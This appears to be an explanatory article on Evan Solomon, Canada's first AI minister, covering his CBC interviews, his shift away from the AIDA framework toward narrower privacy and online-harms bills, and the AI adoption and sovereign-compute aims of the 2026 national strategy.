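# Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, on CBC Radio's The House

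## Who is Evan Solomon, and when did he speak on The House?

Evan Solomon is a Canadian politician and former broadcaster. On 13 May 2025 he became Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. The House is a program on federal politics that Canada's public broadcaster airs on CBC Radio every Saturday and also releases as a podcast. Solomon hosted it from 2011 to 2015, and Catherine Cullen has hosted it since 2022. He has spoken on it as minister at least three times: on 11 October 2025, 6 June 2026 and 19 September 2026.

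### From magazines to cabinet

Solomon came to AI policy through the media. He studied English literature and religious studies at McGill University, and in 1992 he and Andrew Heintzman founded the magazine Shift. They started with about $600, and their first editorial office was in Heintzman's parents' basement, according to *Evan Solomon Wants Canada to Trust AI. Can We Trust Evan Solomon?*, a profile on the site Unpublished. Shift began with fiction and moved on to technology and internet culture, and Solomon left in 1999. He still cites those years as a credential. Asked in Toronto Life's *I was such a nerd* whether he had always been a techie, he said yes and mentioned the magazine. His official biography, the Government of Canada's *The Honourable Evan Solomon* (2025), also lists his ten-year career as an entrepreneur before his two decades in broadcasting.

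Solomon worked at CBC from 1994 to 2015, hosting both The House and the television program Power & Politics in his last few years there. CBC dismissed him in June 2015, after the Toronto Star reported allegations that he had secretly taken commissions for brokering art sales to people he knew through his job. One of the people the Star named was Mark Carney, who put Solomon in cabinet ten years later. Solomon's official biography mentions neither The House nor the dismissal. After leaving CBC, he hosted political programs on the private network CTV and on talk radio. In 2022 he moved to New York to become publisher of GZERO Media, a world-affairs outlet owned by the political-risk firm Eurasia Group.

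He told Toronto Life that he was in that job when Carney called. He said nothing was guaranteed, but he found it hard to live in the United States and watch President Trump bully Canada. He quit in March 2025 to run for the Liberals in Toronto Centre and won the seat on 28 April with 37,907 votes, about three times as many as the second-place Conservative. He became a minister fifteen days later. The new cabinet had 24 new members, 13 of them also new to Parliament, according to the notes to a podcast from CBC's The House. A few months into his term, Maclean's described him in *Evan Solomon Is the Opposite of an AI Doomer* as a veteran journalist whose only earlier involvement in politics was hosting Power & Politics. When Cullen questioned him, Solomon had spent years asking ministers the same kind of question but had almost no record as a legislator.

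### What the ministry controls

Carney created the new title without creating a department for it. Solomon relies on the staff of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the industry department, whose own minister was Mélanie Joly. He also took charge of the Federal Economic Development Agency for Southern Ontario, which funds businesses in that region. When Toronto Life asked him whether the job came down to digitizing the government and encouraging companies to adopt AI, he called that "partly right" and said his task was to develop "a sovereign AI strategy". He said Carney had created the post based on the idea that AI is as transformative as the printing press.

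That gave him a strategy to write and a case to make in public. His colleagues were responsible for much of the law that affects AI, and within weeks of the appointment Michael Geist, who holds a research chair in internet law at the University of Ottawa, asked in *Solomon’s Choice* (2025) who was really going to lead. Geist reviewed the portfolios. Industry had been responsible for AI policy and had introduced a bill combining privacy reform with rules for AI, which failed to get through the House of Commons. Canadian Heritage, then under Steven Guilbeault, had an important role in copyright law, which affects whether developers may train models on material they scrape from the internet. Geist also listed Justice, Public Safety and the Treasury Board, which are responsible, respectively, for criminal law, for policing and national security, and for the rules on the government's own use of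 technology.

Geist expected AI to become a matter of "shared responsibility", which in his experience means long delays while officials seek consensus and protect their turf. In its introduction to *Carney is “Horny” for Productivity, Can A.I. Minister Evan Solomon Bring It?* (2025), the podcast company Canadaland called it "unclear" how AI fitted into the government's mandate at all.

A year later the responsibility was indeed shared, though Solomon's part in it had grown. In its *Q&A* with him, the technology news site BetaKit called him one of the key players in Ottawa on privacy, deepfakes, social media and online surveillance, as well as on the AI strategy. But when the government introduced an online harms bill in June 2026 with new rules for AI chatbots, Marc Miller, the culture minister, explained it on CBC's The House. *The Two Weeks That Reshaped Canada's Digital Policy* (Geist,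 2026) also begins its account of that month with an announcement by Miller. The national AI strategy came out almost thirteen months after Solomon's appointment, "after a long wait," according to the program's notes. That fits Geist's forecast of delay, but the date alone cannot show whether bargaining between departments caused it.

### "Will AI make or break Canada?"

Solomon had been minister for almost five months when Cullen interviewed him for the episode of 11 October 2025, and he had no AI statute to administer. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), part of the 2022 bill C-27, would have placed legal duties on those responsible for "high-impact" AI systems, but it never passed. The government was preparing a new national AI strategy through a hurried consultation. Cynthia Khoo, a senior fellow at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, criticized this "national sprint"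 in the lab's *The AI Hype-Machine* (2025).

The whole episode was about AI. The notes to CBC's *Will AI make or break Canada?* (2025) describe a government "charging ahead" with the technology to strengthen the economy and make the country a global powerhouse, and experts who warn that mishandling it could be disastrous. Cullen's interview with the minister was meant to show how Ottawa planned to "straddle the line between innovation and safety". The producers' wording assumes that innovation and safety are on opposite sides. A minister who believes that rules help people trust and buy AI products, or that early rules drive companies away, would describe the relationship differently.

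Seven guests spoke in just under 49 minutes. Cullen went to Montreal to see the work of Frédéric Leblond, founder of Reveal Surgical and co-inventor of a device called the Sentry, as an example of what AI might do for medicine. Tommy Brasseur, a master's student at Polytechnique Montréal, was also a guest. Valérie Pisano, who runs Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, argued for more guardrails to protect Canadians. Mila is described in the notes as Canada's largest AI research institute. Angela Adam handles government relations for eStruxture, a data-centre company. Hamish van der Ven heads a lab on business, sustainability and technology at the University of British Columbia, and Noel Baldwin directs the Future Skills Centre, which works on job training. Their fields match the two subjects listed for experts in the notes, the environment and the job market.

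Solomon is last in both the list and the description. If the guests also spoke in that order, listeners heard about a promising medical device, a plea for guardrails, and the possible harm to the environment and to workers before they heard from the government. An equal split would have given each guest about seven minutes, but the minister's actual time is not in the notes. He was the only politician on the program, so any challenge had to come from Cullen or from what the other guests had said.

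### The two later appearances

The second interview aired on 6 June 2026, two days after Carney announced the strategy, "AI for All". Solomon was in Montreal promoting it on 5 June, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). The House ran the interview in an episode titled *Is Carney's strategy truly 'AI For All'?* (2026), from CBC.

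This time the notes give the order of the interviews. Cullen first spoke about employment, children's safety and the environment with three people the notes call "AI experts and skeptics". They were Jake Hirsch-Allen of the policy institute The Dais, Kristen Thomasen, who holds a chair in law and robotics at the University of Windsor, and van der Ven, who had also appeared in the October episode. Solomon followed, to explain why Canadians need to understand a technology they have little trust in. In October, the producers had wanted to know how the government would balance two aims. Now there was a finished document, which encouraged people to learn and use AI and held out the hope of 250,000 new jobs, and the difficulty was public distrust. The guest list also includes a librarian from the Toronto Public Library and a marketing consultant. The 49-minute episode also covered trade talks with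 the United States and included a long farewell interview with the outgoing Governor General, Mary Simon.

Solomon's third appearance, on 19 September 2026, was on a panel that Cullen moderated at an AI and technology conference, which CBC calls Canada's largest. The House broadcast the panel in an episode whose title and opening were about Carney's proposed alliance with the European Union and news of an American deal over Greenland. The other panelists were Karsten Wildberger, Germany's minister for digital transformation, and two founders of AI companies, Aidan Gomez of Cohere in Canada and Samuel Weinbach of Aleph Alpha in Germany. Cullen asked the panel about warnings from within the AI industry that the technology could kill everyone, and what middle powers such as Canada and Germany could do about it.

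The September panel included no independent researcher or critic, which matters when weighing its discussion. Its members were two ministers whose job is to promote digital industry and two men who build AI models. In June, by contrast, three outside experts had gone over the strategy before the minister spoke. Murad Hemmadi, who covers AI for the business news site The Logic, offered some outside comment afterwards on the September panel and on another about data centres, in which Gomez appeared with Mirko Bibic, the chief executive of the telephone company Bell.

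### How complete the record is

The count of three comes from the program's episode lists, which name the guests for most weeks. CBC does not list Solomon between his appointment and the end of July 2025. Joly was the minister who came on four days after the cabinet took office to discuss the new government's economic plans. Between 30 July 2025 and 9 May 2026, the lists name Solomon only for the October episode. Later lists add one appearance each in June and September 2026, and the entries from 17 October to 28 November 2026 do not mention him.

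The number of appearances is given as "at least three" because the notes for two episodes of the podcast don't name the guests. These were hour-long specials on the federal budget (4 November 2025) and the spring economic update (28 April 2026), in which the hosts spoke with politicians, experts and voters. Solomon may have been among them, though nothing suggests that he was. His interview of 16 June 2026, which CBC titled *Minister thinks AI is worth the risk* (2026), is not counted because it aired on The Current, a different CBC Radio program.

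The House also covered AI several times without Solomon. After news emerged in February 2026 that OpenAI had not told police about troubling content from an account belonging to the shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the program asked Hemmadi whether technology companies can regulate themselves. In May it interviewed Manitoba's premier, Wab Kinew, about his province's plan to ban AI chatbots for children, and in June it discussed the new federal privacy bill with Jim Balsillie, co-founder of BlackBerry. It is unclear from the notes whether the producers asked for Solomon on those occasions.

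CBC released the audio of all three of Solomon's appearances, with notes that give the title, date, guests and a paragraph or two on the subject. No public transcript appears to exist. The podcast app Metacast, which carries CBC's October notes, advertises transcripts to people who install it, but such apps usually produce them by machine, so anyone quoting from one would have to check it against the recording. CBC's notes don't quote Solomon. They are good evidence of who took part and what Cullen set out to ask, but they don't show how he answered, whether he conceded anything, or which of the other guests' points she put to him.

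His exact words on the same subjects are on record elsewhere. Nine days after the June interview, he appeared before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, whose *Evidence* (2026) is an official transcript of the session. He has also given print interviews and speeches. These remarks show what he was arguing at the time, but they do not prove that he said the same things to Cullen.

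## How does his approach to regulation differ from AIDA?

AIDA would have put one set of duties on the companies behind risky AI systems in any industry. Solomon dropped that plan in favour of narrower laws. In June 2026 he introduced a privacy bill, and Marc Miller introduced another bill on social media and chatbots. Neither had passed by early December 2026.

### What AIDA would have required

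The government introduced AIDA on 16 June 2022 as the last of three parts of Bill C-27, after a new private-sector privacy law and a tribunal to hear appeals under that law. Its broad definition of an AI system, as quoted by the law firm AHBL, covered any technology that processes "data related to human activities" by machine learning or a similar technique to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions. AIDA applied to anyone who designed, developed, supplied or ran such a system in international or interprovincial trade, except federal government institutions.

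Most of AIDA's duties applied only to "high-impact" systems, which the 2022 text left cabinet to define later by regulation. In a debate recorded on openparliament.ca, Green MP Elizabeth May called this a tautology, because a system was high-impact if it met criteria in regulations that nobody had written yet.

Under AIDA, whoever was responsible for an AI system would have had to assess whether it was high-impact and record their reasons. If it was, they would have had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, monitor whether their precautions worked, and publish a plain-language description of the system's purpose and those precautions. They would also have had to tell the minister as soon as feasible if its use caused material harm or was likely to. Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023) gives the definition of "harm" as physical or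 psychological injury, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. Damage to an election or to a community as a whole would not have counted.

AIDA put the industry minister in charge of enforcement. The minister could order an audit or, where a system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, order people to stop using it. An AI and Data Commissioner would "support the Minister", according to Blakes' *Federal Government Proposes New Law*. The commissioner would be a senior official in the minister's department, which also promoted the AI industry. Critics objected to that arrangement from the start.

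Under AIDA, the maximum fine for a company that neglected its duties was $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater. AIDA also created a few crimes, such as knowingly supplying a system that was likely to cause serious injury and then did. The maximum fine for those was $25 million or 5% of revenue, and an individual could go to prison for up to five years less a day.

### The amendments of 2023

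On 24 April 2023, the House of Commons finished second reading of C-27, the debate on the bill's general principle, and sent the bill to the industry committee. On 28 November, François-Philippe Champagne, then Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, gave the committee a rewritten AIDA. His letter grouped the changes under five headings: high-impact systems, alignment with other countries' rules, the division of duties along the supply chain, general-purpose systems, and a stronger role for the commissioner.

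The first change answered May's objection. Instead of leaving the definition to regulations, the bill would list seven kinds of use that made a system high-impact: decisions about employment, decisions about whether and on what terms to provide someone with a service, the processing of biometric data, the moderation and ranking of online content, health care and emergency services, decisions by courts and tribunals, and policing. Cabinet could alter the list later. The change on general-purpose systems was a response to ChatGPT and its competitors, which appeared after the government wrote the original bill. It covered systems designed for use "in many fields and for many purposes", including purposes nobody had in mind during development. These systems would have separate duties because a law based on intended uses fits them badly.

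These changes were substantial, but they came seventeen months after the bill, and they supported the complaint that the government had legislated first and worked out the content afterwards. They also did not address how the bill had been written. Andrew Clement, a professor emeritus of computer science at the University of Toronto, counted 216 businesses and industry groups, 28 academic organizations and nine civil society groups in public records of the consultations on C-27. BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation* reports his figures and notes widespread criticism that the process favoured business.

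The committee had not finished with C-27 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued in January 2025. Prorogation ends a session, and government bills that have not passed die with it, so both AIDA and the privacy reform in C-27 died. It was the second privacy reform to fail this way in five years, after Bill C-11 of 2020.

### From "over-indexing" to "light, tight, right"

Solomon gave his first speech as minister on 10 June 2025, at a Canada 2020 think tank event in Ottawa. He said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", according to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation*. He compared AI innovation to a bucking bronco, and said the aim was not to saddle it but to make sure "the horse doesn't kick people in the face". The old bill was "not gone", he said, but the government would have to re-examine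 it. It would still regulate, but in steps, starting with privacy and data.

Solomon's main argument, as reported by Global News, was that constraints on AI had not worked internationally and that neither Washington nor Beijing wanted to accept any. He called it a waste of time for Canada to consult thousands of people, devise its own solution and "go it alone". This is a reasonable argument against Canada trying to regulate how the largest models are built, since most of that work happens elsewhere. It is a much weaker argument against rules for how a bank or an employer in Canada may use an AI product, and most of the uses on the 2023 list were of that kind.

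People in the industry heard the speech as a change of direction. Adithya Rao, an investment director at the federally funded AI group Scale AI, called it a "shift from regulation to adoption" and said it was exactly what the country's AI companies needed. In the same speech, Solomon praised software made by Ada, a customer-service company. But Ada's chief executive, Mike Murchison, argued in a memo that BetaKit describes for both much wider use of AI and the reintroduction of Bill C-27, with new provisions that would treat AI as a public good.

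Solomon later ruled out reviving the bill wholesale and adopted the slogan "light, tight, right" for what he wanted instead. The first two words are in tension, since a light law requires little of companies and a tight one is hard for them to get around. A law can be both if it covers a small number of things firmly, which also fairly describes the bills that followed.

The 30-day consultation of October 2025 came before those. Solomon had also appointed a task force on the new national strategy, and its members gave him conflicting advice. Ron Deibert, the director of the Citizen Lab, refused to take part. Four months earlier, Solomon had been dismissive of mass consultation, but he was talking then about a made-in-Canada set of regulations, while the October consultation was about a strategy.

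### The two bills of June 2026

On 15 June 2026, Solomon introduced Bill C-36, the privacy reform he had said would come first. It would replace the privacy rules in the current federal statute, which dates from the turn of the century, with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. This is the third such attempt in six years, according to Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026). The bill would let people have their data deleted and treat children's information as sensitive. It would also restrict surveillance pricing, which means setting a customer's price using data about that customer, as Stan (2026) reports in *Canada proposes privacy overhaul that would curb surveillance pricing*.

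Bill C-36 contains no successor to AIDA. WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private-Sector Privacy Law* describes AI regulation as "effectively unbundled" from privacy. The bill's remaining AI rules cover automated decision systems, as did the privacy part of C-27. Organizations must disclose that they use such systems and give people an explanation when a system makes a prediction, recommendation or decision that could significantly affect them.

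The bill would also transfer enforcement of private-sector privacy law from the Privacy Commissioner, an independent officer of Parliament, to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. The commission could seek penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, rising to $25 million or 5% for certain offences, according to Gowling WLG. These figures are the same as AIDA's, so the "light" approach does not lower the maximum penalties.

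Solomon promised in September 2026 that the new regulator would have "teeth", as Nichols (2026) reported in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* objects less to the regulator's powers than to who oversees it. According to OpenMedia, cabinet would appoint the commission, which would report to Solomon, who is also responsible for attracting foreign AI investors. Critics of AIDA's commissioner had made much the same point. A commission with its own statute would be more independent of the minister than AIDA's commissioner, an official in the minister's department, would have been. For privacy, though, the bill is a step back, because the commission would be less independent than the current watchdog.

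The new duties for AI companies are in Miller's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. Its best-known provision would bar children under 16 from holding social media accounts, except on services whose safety plans the regulator approves. The bill would also require the companies behind major chatbots to act "responsibly". They would have to lower the risk of a chatbot communicating harmful content and set up crisis protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Solomon had announced no such law in June 2025. Miller told MPs that online hate leads to real violence and gave the Tumbler Ridge shooting as an example.

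May's question about AIDA could also be asked about C-34, since much of the bill is still unspecified. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, counts dozens of key issues left to future regulations and notes that one MP defended this by claiming a complete bill would run to 1,500 pages. The bill also relies on a commission that does not yet exist. A Conservative MP, citing government estimates, told the House that appointing the commission and getting it to issue rules or guidance would take 12 to 18 months or more.

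The two bills have moved at different speeds. C-34 was before the heritage committee by early November 2026. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), a post on the Canadian media policy blog MediaPolicy.ca, reported that as of 5 December, one day of public testimony was left and amendments were due in the new year. The main disputes were over the age ban and the definition of hate speech. As of 25 August, Parliament's record of C-36 showed no activity since its first reading on 15 June.

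| | AIDA (part of Bill C-27) | Bill C-36 | Bill C-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | High-impact AI systems in interprovincial or international trade; also general-purpose systems under the 2023 amendments | Personal information used in commercial activity, and data on staff and job applicants in federally regulated businesses | Large social media platforms and major AI chatbots |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce risks, monitor, keep records, publish a description, report material harm | Obtain consent, delete data on request, disclose and explain automated decisions | Act responsibly, reduce harmful content, follow a safety plan, have crisis protocols |
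| Regulator | Industry minister, supported by an AI and Data Commissioner | Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission | Digital Safety Commission, which would also take on privacy under C-36 |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million or 3% of global revenue; $25 million or 5%, and prison for individuals, for the gravest offences | $10 million or 3% of global revenue; $25 million or 5% for certain offences | Multi-million-dollar fines |
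| Status | Died in January 2025 | First reading 15 June 2026; no second-reading debate by 25 August | In committee in December 2026 |

### A hiring tool under both regimes

Suppose a company in Vancouver sells software that scores job applications, and a national chain of clothing stores uses it to decide whom to interview. The software has learned to mark down people with gaps in their work history. Many of them are women who took time off to raise children.

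Under the 2022 version of AIDA, nobody could have known whether the law applied until cabinet issued its criteria. Under the 2023 version, it would have applied because recruitment was on the list. The vendor would have had to check for biased output, which the bill defined to include bias on grounds such as sex, before the chain used the product. The chain, as operator, would have had to monitor the results and publish a description of the tool. If either had found that the tool was keeping people out of jobs, the duty to report material harm might well have applied, since economic loss to an individual counted. The minister could have ordered an audit. A rejected applicant would have gained little directly, though, because AIDA gave individuals no right to complain or to sue.

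Bill C-36 starts from the applicant's data, and whether it covers that data depends first on who the employer is. Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) explains that the bill, like the present law, covers two kinds of personal information: what an organization handles in the course of commercial activity, and what it holds about its own workers. Under the present law, the second category includes job applicants but applies only to federally regulated businesses such as banks, airlines and telephone companies. If C-36 keeps that limit, a woman turned down by a clothing chain, which is not federally regulated, would have no right under the bill to learn why the software scored her as it did.

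If she had applied to a bank, she would have one. The bank would have to disclose that it uses an automated system and explain the score if it could significantly affect her. She could also ask the bank to delete her file. But the bill has no equivalent of AIDA's duty to look for bias before harm occurs, so the pattern would be discovered only if enough applicants asked for explanations and somebody compared the answers. C-34 would not help in either case, because a scoring tool is neither a social media platform nor a chatbot.

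Human rights law applies to both the chain and the bank, even when the discrimination happens through software. But a complainant has to suspect the software, and people who never get an interview seldom learn what screened them out. AIDA would have made the companies, which have the data, responsible for checking for discrimination.

### Narrow laws and the gaps between them

The history of C-27 is the best argument for Solomon's method. Privacy reform had wide support, but it waited years in a bill that also contained a contested, half-written AI law, and both were lost when the bill died. With separate bills, one can fail without stopping the other. C-34 reached committee in under five months, while C-27 took ten. That comparison is limited evidence, since Carney's Liberals have a majority and Trudeau's did not, and Solomon's own bill has been slow.

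Narrow laws are also easier to write well. Legislators who want to regulate "high-impact" AI in every industry must either leave the term undefined, as in 2022, or list what it covers, as in 2023, and then keep revising the list. A chatbot bill addresses a known product and harms that have already occurred. Companies can more easily tell what such a bill requires of them, and legislators can pass it before experts agree on a theory of AI risk.

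The hiring example shows that the two bills leave gaps. AIDA's amended list also included health care, biometrics and decisions about access to services. C-36 would require disclosure and explanation where those systems use personal data, but nobody would have to test them for bias or report the harm they did. General-purpose models are another gap. C-34 would cover the companies that run major chatbots, but it would not obviously cover the same model sold to businesses as a component. AIDA's 2023 amendments, by contrast, set separate requirements for such models.

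C-34 is narrower than AIDA but still has the vagueness that people disliked in AIDA. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, told The Canadian Press that C-34 was an important first step but that its effectiveness would depend on how the details were worked out. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, suggested to the heritage committee that the bill itself require safety plans to deal with addictive design, recommender systems and content moderation, so that companies know from the first day what the regulator will look for. According to MediaPolicy.ca, Miller had a chance to endorse the idea when he testified but did not.

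On balance, there is a strong case for splitting up C-27 but a weaker one for dropping its AI duties altogether. Solomon's stated reasons, foreign competition and the futility of acting alone, do not explain why an employer in Canada should have no duty to check its software for bias. Delay adds to the problem. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) cites an estimate by Geist that C-36 will not take effect until about 2030. If he is right, the applicant at the bank will be able to get an explanation about eight years after C-27 first proposed it.

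## What does he want from AI adoption and sovereign compute?

Solomon wants far more Canadian businesses to use AI because he expects it to raise productivity. He also wants more of the computing behind it to be under Canadian control. The national AI strategy of June 2026, "AI for All", sets targets of 60% business adoption by 2034 and up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031. Adoption is rising fast, but there is much less evidence that it makes companies more productive, and the largest computing projects are still plans.

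### The case for adoption

In a July 2025 interview with BNN Bloomberg, Solomon said Canada has some of the world's best AI researchers, but its companies are slow to use AI "to drive productivity and to drive growth". He thought business owners were hesitating because they had seen little proof that it would help their profits.

Weak productivity growth is a concern in Canada. Output per hour grew by about 3% a year in the 1960s and 1970s but by 1% a year between 2000 and 2019, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *From Hype to Output*. It fell from mid-2020 to mid-2023 and has grown by less than 1% a year since. Paul Samson, president of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, said in The Canadian Press' *Carney has sketched the broad strokes of an AI policy* (2025) that the prime minister needs growth, which is "hard to come by", and that AI can provide some of it.

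A company that would profit from AI already has a reason to buy it. When BetaKit asked Solomon in July 2026 why the government should promote it anyway, he said he didn't want only early adopters to benefit, and he compared AI to rural broadband, the CBC network and pencils in schools. This is a good reason to make AI available everywhere, but a weaker one for an adoption target, because a business that could use AI and decides it doesn't need to isn't being left out.

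### Is adoption low, and does it pay?

Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports that 19.2% of businesses said in the second quarter of 2026 that they had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous year, up from 12.2% in 2025 and 6.1% in 2024. The share was above 40% in finance and in the information and cultural industries, but 9.2% in construction and 4.5% in agriculture, forestry and fishing.

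Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* gives adoption as "12 percent today", but that was the 2025 figure. The new figure, which Statistics Canada published a week after the launch, is about seven points higher, so that much of the 48-point rise from 12% to 60% happened before the strategy existed. The strategy also puts adoption among small and medium-sized businesses at about 8%, against 26% in Germany. These businesses make up 99% of all Canadian businesses, so the 8% must come from a different or older measure than the 12%.

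Getting from 19.2% to 60% by 2034 would take about five points a year, which is less than the rise in either of the last two years. Business Data Lab's *Canada's Economy Is Fragile* has a slow and a fast curve for projected adoption, and actual adoption in 2025 was close to the slow one. If the slow curve starts in 2024, as its midpoint implies, it passes 60% in about 2031, so Canada could reach the target without the strategy. However, 40% of businesses told Statistics Canada that AI was not relevant to them. Unless some of them change their minds, all the remaining businesses would have to adopt AI to reach 60%.

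The government calls this a "translation problem", meaning that businesses have not yet seen AI products that suit them. Some businesses may be right that AI doesn't suit them. For agriculture, the strategy cites a Saskatchewan grain farm that uses AI-assisted soil maps, and a figure of more than 80% of the largest farms using or planning to use digital tools. That figure covers all digital tools, not just AI.

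The link from adoption to productivity is the weakest step in the argument. Lowey (2024) reports in *Canadian business innovation and advanced technology adoption failing to improve productivity* that Guy Gellatly and Wulong Gu of Statistics Canada found little evidence that innovation by Canadian businesses had led to productivity growth. Their study covered advanced technology in general and came out when few businesses used AI and AI was much less capable than it is now. The finding is a reason for caution about Solomon's claim, but does not refute it.

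The strategy's own evidence is some success stories and a forecast that AI will raise labour productivity by 0.3% to 1.1% a year even without the strategy. One story is about CHARTWatch, a system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto that warns staff when a patient is about to get worse. Unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26% after the hospital turned it on. This is a serious result, but it comes from one carefully designed tool. The adoption rate counts a shop with a chatbot the same way as a hospital with CHARTWatch, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean a more productive economy. The Bank of Canada found that more than two-thirds of business leaders use AI themselves in a typical week, but that broad use across their operations remains limited.

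### The money and the 250,000 jobs

Stan (2026), in *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy with papal nudge on safety*, puts the cost of the strategy at $2.3 billion. The main new sums in the document add up to roughly that:

| Item | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Access Fund | $700 million | Affordable computing for small and medium-sized businesses |
| Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative | $500 million | Adoption and commercialization across the country |
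| Canadian Tech Growth Fund | $500 million | Capital for AI companies, sometimes in return for a federal stake |
| First "AI mission" | $200 million | Better health outcomes |
| Two health data projects | $200 million | Linking and using health records for research |
| National AI institutes | $130 million | Turning research into companies |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | $50 million | Tracking risks and evaluating models |
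| Creative Technology Program | $50 million | Helping artists use AI on their own terms |
| CanCode | $30 million | Digital skills from kindergarten to grade 12 |

The Business Development Bank of Canada also has a $500 million program to finance AI tools for smaller businesses.

The jobs estimate is less certain than the spending. The strategy's list of goals includes "up to 250,000" new jobs by 2031, but a later passage projects "over 250,000". The Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced 250,000 with no qualifier. The strategy gives no method for the estimate, but officials said at a briefing before the launch that they had modelled a "high adoption scenario" by sector, according to CP24's *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (2026). The 250,000 is therefore what the government expects if businesses adopt AI quickly, and the strategy does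 not subtract the jobs that AI might eliminate.

Signal49 Research, formerly the Conference Board of Canada, had projected in January that AI and automation could eliminate 550,000 jobs by 2030 as businesses restructure. The officials neither accepted nor disputed this, and said they would monitor displacement. Solomon called the plan a "pro-worker job strategy" on CTV the same day. Asked about job losses, he conceded that AI can be "disruptive" and pointed to training.

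So far, surveys of employers support neither number. Nearly 90% of the businesses that used AI in 2025 reported no change in employment, according to BetaKit's *StatsCan finds AI adoption has doubled in businesses*. The Bank of Canada's *Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications* (2026) reports that business leaders surveyed in December 2025 expected little effect on jobs within a year and a modest net loss over three years. That loss would be much smaller than 550,000 jobs, but the government's number is a gain.

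The strategy also promises up to 90,000 "AI-related" jobs and placements for young people. Half would come through the Student Work Placement Program and Canada Summer Jobs, so many would be temporary. Melissa Lantsman, the Conservatives' deputy leader, said her party did not believe the figure, given that the country had lost more than 112,000 jobs since January.

### Low trust, and the doubts raised on The House

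Solomon addressed Canadians' low trust in AI on The House in June, according to CBC's notes, and surveys have documented it. Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI and 44th for training and literacy in a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which the government cites in the strategy. Canadians are about evenly split on whether AI is good for society (34%) or harmful (36%), and half consider it a threat to humanity. In an Ipsos survey of 30 countries, Canada was the least enthusiastic about AI products, Global News reported in its review of Solomon's first year. The survey found that 31% of Canadians were excited about them and two-thirds were nervous.

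The government expects people who understand AI to trust it and then use it. The strategy calls low literacy and low trust "the binding constraints" on adoption and offers free training to everyone. This diagnosis looks doubtful for businesses. When Statistics Canada asked them what limited their use of AI, 40% saw no relevance, while 13.4% named cybersecurity or privacy and 10.6% named cost.

Training may not address the public's concerns, because people who want rules have not necessarily misunderstood the technology. In the October 2025 consultation, ordinary Canadians worried about risks and called for "strong" regulation, while industry and scientists were optimistic. Wendy Wong, who studies AI and human rights at the University of British Columbia Okanagan, told Global News she had heard Solomon promise "principled" adoption and wanted to know what the principles were.

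Children's safety, also discussed in that episode, raises the same difficulty. CP24 found the strategy vague about which protections would come and when. The two bills of June 2026 came soon after, but neither is law. The strategy also funds AI lessons from kindergarten and promises every post-secondary student access to an AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks for its user. If the lessons and agents arrive before the new laws take effect, young people will be using more AI under the old rules.

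### What makes computing sovereign?

A data centre in Canada can still depend on foreign companies and governments. Its location determines whose power grid it uses and where the construction jobs are, but whoever owns it can raise prices, sell the site or cut off a customer. Foreign governments, as well as Canada's, may be able to demand the data in it. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from service providers under US jurisdiction even if they store it abroad. Even a Canadian-owned data centre in Canada needs chips and AI models, which a foreign supplier or government could withhold.

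The strategy calls for infrastructure under Canadian control and Canadian law that no foreign government can shut off, and describes the country's data centres and cloud services as "largely foreign-owned and controlled". It acknowledges that companies abroad make almost all the advanced chips. Its "build-partner-buy" approach is to build important things in Canada where possible, and otherwise to work with allies or buy what is on the market. Solomon told MPs in early 2026 that "sovereignty is not isolation" and defined it as having the capacity to choose, according to the Standing Committee on Science and Research's *Evidence of meeting #22 for Science and Research*.

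Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments, is a good test case for sovereign compute because it uses a data centre in Canada that belongs to an American company. The difference in ownership is easy to miss, and Canadaland's *Evan Almighty* (2025) carries a clarification that the data centre is American-owned and Cohere is not.

The arrangement meets the location test but not the ownership test. Whether American law reaches the data depends on who controls it. An order to the building's owner may produce a great deal if the owner also runs the machines and can read what is on them, but nothing useful if Cohere encrypts its customers' files and keeps the keys. As for supply, the chips are not Canadian. The model was, but it is now a joint effort because Cohere has since merged with the German company Aleph Alpha.

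Whether this is sovereign enough depends on what worries the customer. A Canadian hospital worried about American court orders would want to know who holds the encryption keys, while a defence department worried about being cut off would care more about who owns the system and where its chips come from. The public supercomputer that the government plans to build by 2031 could be sovereign in location, ownership and law, but it would probably still run on imported chips.

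### What Ottawa has paid for and signed

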